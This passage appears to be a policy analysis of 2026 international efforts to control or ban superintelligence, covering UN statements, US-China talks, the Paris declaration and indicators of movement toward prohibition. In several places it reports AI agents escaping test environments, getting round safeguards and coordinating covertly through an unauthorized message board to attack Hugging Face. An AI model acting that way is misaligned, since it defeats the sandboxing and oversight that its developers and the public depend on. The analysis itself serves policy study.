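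In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, the leaders begin with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies, then describe a problem in the sense of stage two. They warn that AI's rapid development poses serious risks "if not appropriately managed", and mention systems that have got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

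They also write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they never mention superintelligence. Campaigners could read the sentence as an implicit ban on superintelligence, since many believe that nobody could control one. A company that thinks it can keep control of one could accept the same sentence without changing its plans.

The leaders make three requests. They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. "Mandatory" is the strongest word in the statement, but the leaders do not promise a law requiring the tests or explain what should happen to a model that fails. The tests would also take place after the company has built the model, and at least some of the danger arises before deployment, since the OpenAI agents that attacked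 Hugging Face did so during a test.

They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Governments now often depend on the companies to tell them what went wrong. Shared reports would give governments better evidence, which they could use to argue either for a ban or for leaving the industry alone.

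The leaders' most ambitious request is for the members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. A prohibition would also need thresholds and verification, but the leaders only want to explore the idea, and crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. They do not say the developer would have to stop work until the meeting was over.

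Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's page lists 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) mentioned more than 20 leaders on 23 September. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reported 22 countries on 24 September. The statement was open to new signatures, so a country or two may have joined between reports, but it seems more likely that the count of 21 included Finland twice and the count of 22 treated every name as a country.

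Twenty signatories is well short of the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point, and the most important countries are missing. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa did, but no signatory is home to the leading AI companies. The United Arab Emirates signed while planning its AI campus with the United States, so its government evidently saw no conflict between the statement and building on a very large scale.

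The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, welcomed the call but considered it insufficient. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), called the proposed institution and the companies' offer to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but warned governments not to give companies a liability shield in return. His warning is sensible, because a company that has passed an official test will probably argue in court that it did everything that could be expected of it.

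### The same week at the United Nations

The statement appeared as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The center adds that Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

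Aguirre reports that on the Monday, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. This was a milder request than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, because pacing limits how fast companies develop AI without settling whether they should ever build superintelligence. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

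Another UN official, human rights chief Volker Türk, had gone further. According to Brakel, he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. This would restrict the development of AI as well as its release. It would still rely on governments putting pressure on companies, and Türk cannot make any government do so.

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council, chaired by France, held what the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. When the Council debated AI more generally a year earlier, France's delegate called AI "the major technological revolution of our century", according to the UN record. In 2026 the French foreign minister said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's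 ability to understand, assess and control them.

Yoshua Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) includes the executives' proposals.

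Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. If a government wrote this into law, it would be a conditional prohibition on building, which is stricter than the Norway-Finland call for tests before release. But Altman stated this as a principle for companies and did not propose that anyone else should judge the evidence. He asked governments for common standards, rapid incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats.

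Amodei asked for a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons, as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. Nearly all states have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so they would give up little by agreeing. He also wanted a way for states to verify one another's commitments, which would be harder to agree on and would matter more to any later limit on AI development.

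Although the July attack hit Delangue's company, he was the most wary of alarm. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and said that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He thought the greatest danger was a gap in power between attackers and defenders, or between a few countries and everyone else. Both a ban that a few countries could ignore and a race that one company won would widen that gap.

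*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, summarizes the governments' replies. Britain's foreign secretary said that countries could get AI's full benefits only with regulation. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He accepted international dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

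### China and its channel with the United States

China says it wants international rules. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

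None of this is support for a ban. Giving equal weight to development and security means continuing to develop, and China did not sign the Norway-Finland call, even though it was a call for an institution. China may prefer an institution that it designed itself. It also has an interest in rules that would bind American companies, much as Britain had an interest in extending the ban on bombing from balloons. But a self-interested government can be a useful partner in an agreement, and China's public position leaves more room for an agreement than America's does.

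At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In separate accounts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. The names differ only because Trump renamed AI, and the two governments did not agree to discuss superintelligence in particular. Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The next exchange is due by November.

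In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. ChinaTechNews's headline compares the channel to the nuclear hotline, whose history suggests what to expect. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they kept building warheads for another two decades. The hotline reduced the risk of a misunderstanding starting a war without requiring either side to give up weapons.

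Whether the two countries could go further depends on what each expects from winning the race. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 60, winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If the race is safe, winning is better than restraint. If the race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe for everyone, trying to win is worth at most 100 × (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* is above 40 percent.

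However, if the rival is going to race anyway, the danger exists whatever the government does, and the government would probably rather win than lose. Each side will therefore stop only if it believes that the risk is high and that the other side will stop too. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) addresses the second condition, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Better verification would not persuade a government that the risk is high. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, so he presumably puts *p* close to zero.

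### The Paris declaration

On 9 November France brought governments and companies together to sign a declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories were the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only France had not already signed the Norway-Finland call. The United States, China and Britain were again absent.

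The new element was that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Four civil society groups also signed, one of them Bengio's LawZero. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misalignment and loss of control. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which could make it much easier to compare different companies' safety tests. They also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognized, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. Covering a model's whole life goes further than the Norway-Finland call because it could include training.

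The declaration has little legal force of its own. States make treaties with one another or with international organizations, so a text that companies and research groups also sign is a political promise. What the commitment to obey national standards requires also depends on those standards. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work, the federal framework for testing new models is formally voluntary.

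The signatories also affirm a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, useful and widely available. A prohibition regime is unlikely to start this way. When Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, it did not affirm a common responsibility with slave traders for safe voyages. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most advanced AI is not superintelligence and does a great deal of good. But the declaration does not distinguish superintelligence from other advanced AI, so a company trying to build superintelligence can cite it as evidence that six governments approve of its work in general.

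### Two deadlines for the end of 2026

Governments had received a stronger request a year before. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement robustly. The call left governments to decide what to prohibit, so it did not specifically ask for a prohibition on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's statement requested a month later.

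By 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had concluded no such agreement. The capability thresholds in the Norway-Finland call are the nearest equivalent, but they would only bring states together for talks, whereas a red line is supposed to stop people from going further.

In the Security Council's 2025 debate, Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. This was in some ways a much easier request, because governments had been discussing the weapons for more than a decade, had a forum for negotiating and had already agreed on draft elements of a text.

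Support had also grown. In September 2026, more than 70 states declared that they were willing to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates this support, because the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Even so, 98 is about half of the UN's members.

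The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that month for their review conference. The convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, its supporters had retreated to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

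The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. This is some progress, since the experts' previous mandate covered only elements of an agreement. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

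The outcome is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty against superintelligence. Well over a third of the world's states were at least open to binding rules on autonomous weapons, but two powerful states could still block those rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to take the negotiations elsewhere, as Norway did for cluster munitions in 2006. That would probably produce a treaty faster, but a treaty on superintelligence made this way would not bind the countries that matter most.

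### Does regulation lead to prohibition or replace it?

Governments are clearly moving towards regulation. They might still reach a prohibition that way, as they eventually did with drugs.

Whaling also moved from regulation to prohibition. In 1946 the main whaling nations signed a convention to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way, and the commission they set up limited the catch. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7 to set the commercial limits at zero. The commission already had the scientists, the catch records and the legal power to change the limits, so it did not need a new treaty. Norway objected to the ban and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019, but commercial whaling is now a small fraction of what it was.

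An AI institution with similar powers could lower a limit on training or capability until it became a ban on the most dangerous work. Its enforcers, whom Becker counted among moral entrepreneurs, might also press for stricter rules. These possibilities are the best argument for campaigners to support the Norway-Finland call.

But the whaling ban also depended on the voting rule. It needed a three-quarters majority, and by 1982 many members did not hunt whales. If every member had held a veto, as in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Japan alone could have blocked the ban. The leaders who signed the Norway-Finland call did not say how their institution would make decisions. The United States would probably not join a body that could outvote it on AI, and without the United States the body would have no authority over most of the leading companies.

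Alternatively, regulation could replace prohibition by making the activity respectable. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of captives a slave ship could carry for its size, and some abolitionists feared that people would come to think the slave trade only needed better rules. Parliament banned the trade nineteen years later, though the earlier law may have delayed the ban. Tobacco is a clearer example of regulation replacing prohibition, because most countries have joined a tobacco control treaty without banning cigarettes.

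The language of the recent AI agreements fits this second reading better. The governments that signed them praise the technology, worry about unequal access to it, and in Paris signed alongside the companies that build it. Drug control agreements also used some language like this in their early decades, so the wording alone does not show what will happen later. The greater difference is that the United States wanted a drug ban from early on and treated regulation as the most it could get, while no government has that attitude towards superintelligence.

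Regulation could also do both at once, by confirming that most AI is lawful and singling out a small part of it for prohibition. Nuclear technology is regulated roughly this way. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their reactors to check that these countries are not making bombs. Völkerrechtsblog uses the agency as a precedent for an AI institution. The arrangement works as well as it does because inspectors can measure uranium, but an AI agency would have no equally precise line to enforce.

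International lawyers have started to take part in the debate, mostly on the side of regulation. A week before the Security Council met, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama.

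States could prohibit superintelligence by treaty or through the UN Security Council. A treaty open to all states would be slow to negotiate, and one among willing states would leave out the rest. The Security Council could act much faster. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against private groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to make it a crime for a company to build superintelligence. France has already argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's authority because it makes knowledge of such weapons easier to get. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution. In 2004 all three wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists, whereas the American government currently wants its companies to reach superintelligence first.

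The main difficulty with relying on regulation to turn into prohibition is how long the change takes. It took 19 years for the slave trade, 36 for whaling and nearly 50 for drugs. OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the experts in Geneva will still be drafting their text on autonomous weapons.

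## What evidence would show movement to the next stage?

The most useful evidence is an event that would be surprising if governments were not moving towards a ban. Such events usually require someone to make a sacrifice or take a risk, as when a government gives up a programme it wanted or a prosecutor takes a powerful company to court. Much of the news about superintelligence in 2027 will be weaker evidence, because it would appear whether or not governments were moving towards a ban.

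The table applies the stage markers to superintelligence.

| Transition | What an observer would see | Why it separates the stages | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to two | A government renounces superintelligence as a national goal and cancels its support | Stage two requires open state involvement to lose legitimacy | National AI strategies, budgets, defence contracts |
| One to two | A major laboratory gives up superintelligence and says that building it would be wrong | A moral objection can survive better safety tests | Company charters, stock-market filings, what the laboratory does with its staff and computers |
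| One to two | Officials start to hide or excuse their support | People make excuses for conduct they expect others to condemn | Parliamentary answers, press briefings, renamed programmes |
| Two to three | A state with frontier developers passes the first criminal statute | That state now has a practical reason to want the same law abroad | Official gazettes, statute books |
| Two to three | A great power sponsors a convention and presses others to join | Private campaigners already want a convention, but no government promotes one | UN speeches, draft resolutions, summit statements |
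| Two to three | States agree to negotiate a ban and have a draft text | Governments have committed themselves to more than discussion | Resolutions, final reports of conferences |
| Three to four | States that host frontier training ratify the convention | Until they join, the ban covers little of the activity | The UN's treaty database, votes in the US Senate and China's legislature |
| Three to four | Prosecutors bring a first case | Stage four includes policing, so a statute is not enough | Court records, justice ministries |
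| Three to four | Inspectors regularly check large data centres | Treaties need institutions that can find violations | The inspectorate's budget, staff and reports |
| Reversal | A parliament repeals its ban, or a state leaves the convention | The activity is lawful again in that country | Parliamentary votes, notices of withdrawal |
| Reversal | A government restarts its programme and says that new methods are safe | Officials again see a problem to manage, not an evil | Defence strategies, research budgets |

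### What would count as each event?

A speech alone would not count as a renunciation. If an American president said the country no longer sought superintelligence while the Defense Department kept funding work towards it, the speech would be closer to an excuse. The stated reason also matters, because a government that cancels a project after running out of electricity has not changed its mind about whether the project was right.

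The same caution applies to companies. A laboratory that has fallen behind loses little by giving up the race, and it would gain if the law then stopped its rivals. The laboratory in the lead has more to lose, so its withdrawal would be much better evidence of a moral objection.

A negotiating mandate on superintelligence would show movement to the next stage only if its wording committed states to negotiating a ban on development. The November talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended without a clear mandate to negotiate, and the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) responded that campaigners must take the issue elsewhere.

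The United States and China have not agreed to anything like this. On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day.

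Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise limits how armies use AI, but either country could keep it and still build superintelligence.

Trump now calls AI "super intelligence," and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A joint promise to control "super intelligence" might therefore concern ordinary chatbots, so future statements from the two countries will need careful reading.

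The first prosecution might be for a lesser offence than building superintelligence. ControlAI's draft British law would also make it a crime to conceal information from officials or obstruct an inspector, with up to two years in prison. These offences are much easier to prove, as tax evasion was for the American prosecutors who convicted Al Capone. Prosecuting them would still show that officials were enforcing the ban.

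A lack of prosecutions would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the police were ignoring the law or that developers were obeying it. The draft would also let companies report accidental breaches without fear of being charged, so a law that worked as intended might produce few trials. Inspection reports would help show whether developers were complying.

### False positives

Several kinds of event look like movement towards prohibition but would be almost as likely without it.

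An open letter adds little evidence now that a campaign clearly exists. Most people can sign with little effort or risk, and the number of signatures depends heavily on how hard the organizers work. A new kind of signatory would be more informative than a larger total. For example, if the serving leader of a country with frontier developers signed a call for a worldwide ban, that would be stronger evidence than another hundred thousand names.

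Companies also pause work for practical reasons. When OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it acted like an airline that grounds its planes after finding a fault and expects to fly them again. The pause would have been evidence of a moral change if OpenAI had fixed the fault and still refused to resume training.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such powers could later help officials enforce a ban, but testing rules alone do not suggest that a government wants one, because a test normally implies that whoever passes may continue. Governments require driving tests, for example, without wanting to abolish driving.

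Export controls aimed at a rival may even show that a government values the technology. The United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new curbs as a strain on relations between the two countries. One test of whether such a rule reflects disapproval of the technology is whether the government would accept the same limit on its own companies.

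Finally, a state can ban something that nobody there does. A country without frontier developers loses little today by banning superintelligence, just as a landlocked country loses nothing by banning whaling. Enough states could pass such laws to reach the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink describe without stopping work at any leading laboratory.

These laws would still have some value because they would close off places developers might otherwise move to. A ban would matter more in a country with cheap electricity and large data centres, since developers would find it more attractive. The United Arab Emirates has no leading laboratory of its own, but a ban there would affect plans for one of the world's largest AI campuses.

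### How much should one event change the estimate?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Let *H* be the hypothesis that states are really moving to stage three, meaning that at least one great power has decided, perhaps privately, to work for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Suppose an observer starts by giving *H* a probability of 10 percent, called the prior. A prior that is low but well above zero fits the advice in the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which also recommended not ruling the two leaders out.

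Now suppose leaders publish another declaration that humans must keep control of AI. The observer thinks such a declaration had a 90 percent chance of appearing within a year if *H* is true, and an 80 percent chance if *H* is false.

Of 1,000 imagined worlds, *H* is true in 100 and false in 900. The declaration appears in 90 of the worlds where *H* is true and 720 of those where it is false, or 810 in all. *H* is true in about 11 percent of those 810 worlds, so seeing the declaration raises an observer's estimate of *H* by only about one percentage point, from 10 percent to 11.

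Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ (P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*))

The vertical bar means "given that". For the declaration, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is again about 0.11.

Next, suppose that the United States and China adopt a mandate to negotiate a ban on developing superintelligence. This is unlikely even if *H* is true, because one government may want a ban and fail to persuade the other. The observer gives it a 20 percent chance within a year if *H* is true. If *H* is false, the chance is 1 percent, because the two governments might still open talks purely for show. In the 1,000 worlds, the mandate appears in 20 where *H* is true and 9 where it is false. The estimated probability of *H* rises from 10 percent to 20 ÷ 29, or 69 percent.

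If both events happen, the probability is easier to calculate using odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. The declaration multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and the mandate multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or 20. The result is 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent, whichever event comes first. This calculation assumes that neither event makes the other more likely, except through *H*.

Declarations are not independent evidence, because governments copy one another's texts. Five more would raise the estimate from 10 to 17 percent if they were independent, but in practice the fifth would add very little to the fourth.

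The result for the mandate depends mostly on the 1 percent chance that the two governments would agree to such talks for show, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were 5 percent, the mandate would raise the estimate only to 31 percent. For a vague mandate, 5 percent is the better figure because governments can more easily agree to one without meaning it.

The absence of a mandate would be much weaker evidence. If a year passed without one, the estimate would fall from 10 percent to about 8 percent, because a mandate is unlikely within a year even if a great power wants a ban.

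### A treaty that licenses a few projects

Suppose a treaty made it a crime everywhere to build superintelligence, except in three licensed projects run by the United States, China and an international agency, and police arrested anyone else who tried. Several stage four indicators would then be present, even though the activity continued with official approval.

Drug control is still a prohibition even though it exempts medicine. The exemption depends on the drug's purpose, and a hospital patient's morphine does not cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. But critics of superintelligence fear that people would lose control of it, and a licensed system could escape as easily as an unlicensed one unless its builders were more careful.

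The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other parties. The treaty has limited the number of nuclear powers, but the governments that have the weapons still consider them legitimate. Licensed superintelligence would also resemble the licensed raiding of ships in stage one.

Whether the treaty counts as a prohibition should depend on what the licence permits. If the three projects may build superintelligence, the treaty regulates the activity and gives them a monopoly, however harshly it treats everyone else. If they may only study how to control weaker systems, the treaty is a prohibition, because nobody may build superintelligence.

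Such a treaty would become a prohibition if the parties stopped renewing the licences. If the number of projects instead grew from three to thirty, that would be evidence that superintelligence was becoming respectable.

### A ban in one middle power

Britain is a middle power, a country with some international influence that is not a great power. If it passed ControlAI's draft, the ban would be more than symbolic because it would affect Google DeepMind. The draft applies when a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organizational steps takes place in Britain, so DeepMind probably could not escape it by renting computers in Texas while its managers stayed in London.

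The British government objects to acting alone. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). A company might well decide that the British market was not worth the legal risk. The objection is stronger against rules for all frontier AI than against a narrow ban on superintelligence, but ControlAI's draft is broad enough for a cautious company to worry about models it already sells.

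The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British ban passed before any treaty would reverse that policy, so it would be good evidence of a change.

The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, which would also give the campaign its first government sponsor. In its first annual report to Parliament, the government would have to set out its negotiating objectives and assess the international forums it might use. But a minister could meet much of this requirement by holding meetings and writing reports.

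Similar early bans have had very different results. A treaty soon followed Belgium's ban on cluster munitions, but few countries joined Iceland and Finland in prohibiting alcohol. A British ban should therefore count as a move to stage three by one government, and as weak evidence about what other governments will do. The evidence would be much stronger if a second country with frontier developers copied the ban, especially a country without a campaign of its own.

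An early sign of such a change might appear in routine parliamentary answers. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The Foreign Office's reply, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described cooperation on testing and on understanding risks but did not use the word "superintelligence". Naming a ban as a British aim in a later answer would require little of the government but would be a clear change of position.

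### What is due to happen in 2027?

Norway may be worth watching because it led the effort that produced the cluster munitions treaty. It will chair Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and make frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced the plan in Copenhagen on 6 November. The ministry says Norway will follow up on the call for control it launched with Finland.

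| Date in 2027 | Event | What would count as movement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new UN secretary-general takes office | A request for a treaty to ban superintelligence, not only to pace AI | The end of António Guterres's second term |
| 3 January | The new US Congress begins its term | Republican sponsors for a new version of the Sanders bill, or a committee vote on it | The Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution |
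| January | The US-China trade truce is due to expire, though both sides agreed to maintain it | None directly, but a collapse would make a negotiating mandate less likely | BigGo Finance |
| During the year | Britain chairs the G20 | A commitment to negotiate limits on development, beyond common safeguards | Business Quarter |
| During the year | Norway chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation | A joint proposal for a convention with a draft text | Nordic Defence Sector |
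| During the year | The UN holds its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York | A group of states that asks for a ban | The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 |
| September | World leaders speak at the UN General Assembly | A great power that proposes a convention | The Assembly's regular calendar |
| 2027 and 2028 | Government experts discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva | Agreement on a binding text, which would be an encouraging precedent | The mandate adopted in November 2026 |

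The British G20 presidency is probably the best opportunity for a declaration. According to Breese, Burnham told his party's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". A code would be another false positive unless it limited what companies may build. Because the G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, strong wording in its final statement would be more surprising than the same wording from twenty willing countries, and therefore better evidence.

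In the British Parliament, a government decision to give Sobel's bill debating time would be a real change. A new date would mean little without ministers' support. On the day set for the bill's second reading, the agenda began with other members' bills on housing, cancer and the health of coastal communities. A private member's bill also lapses if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session.
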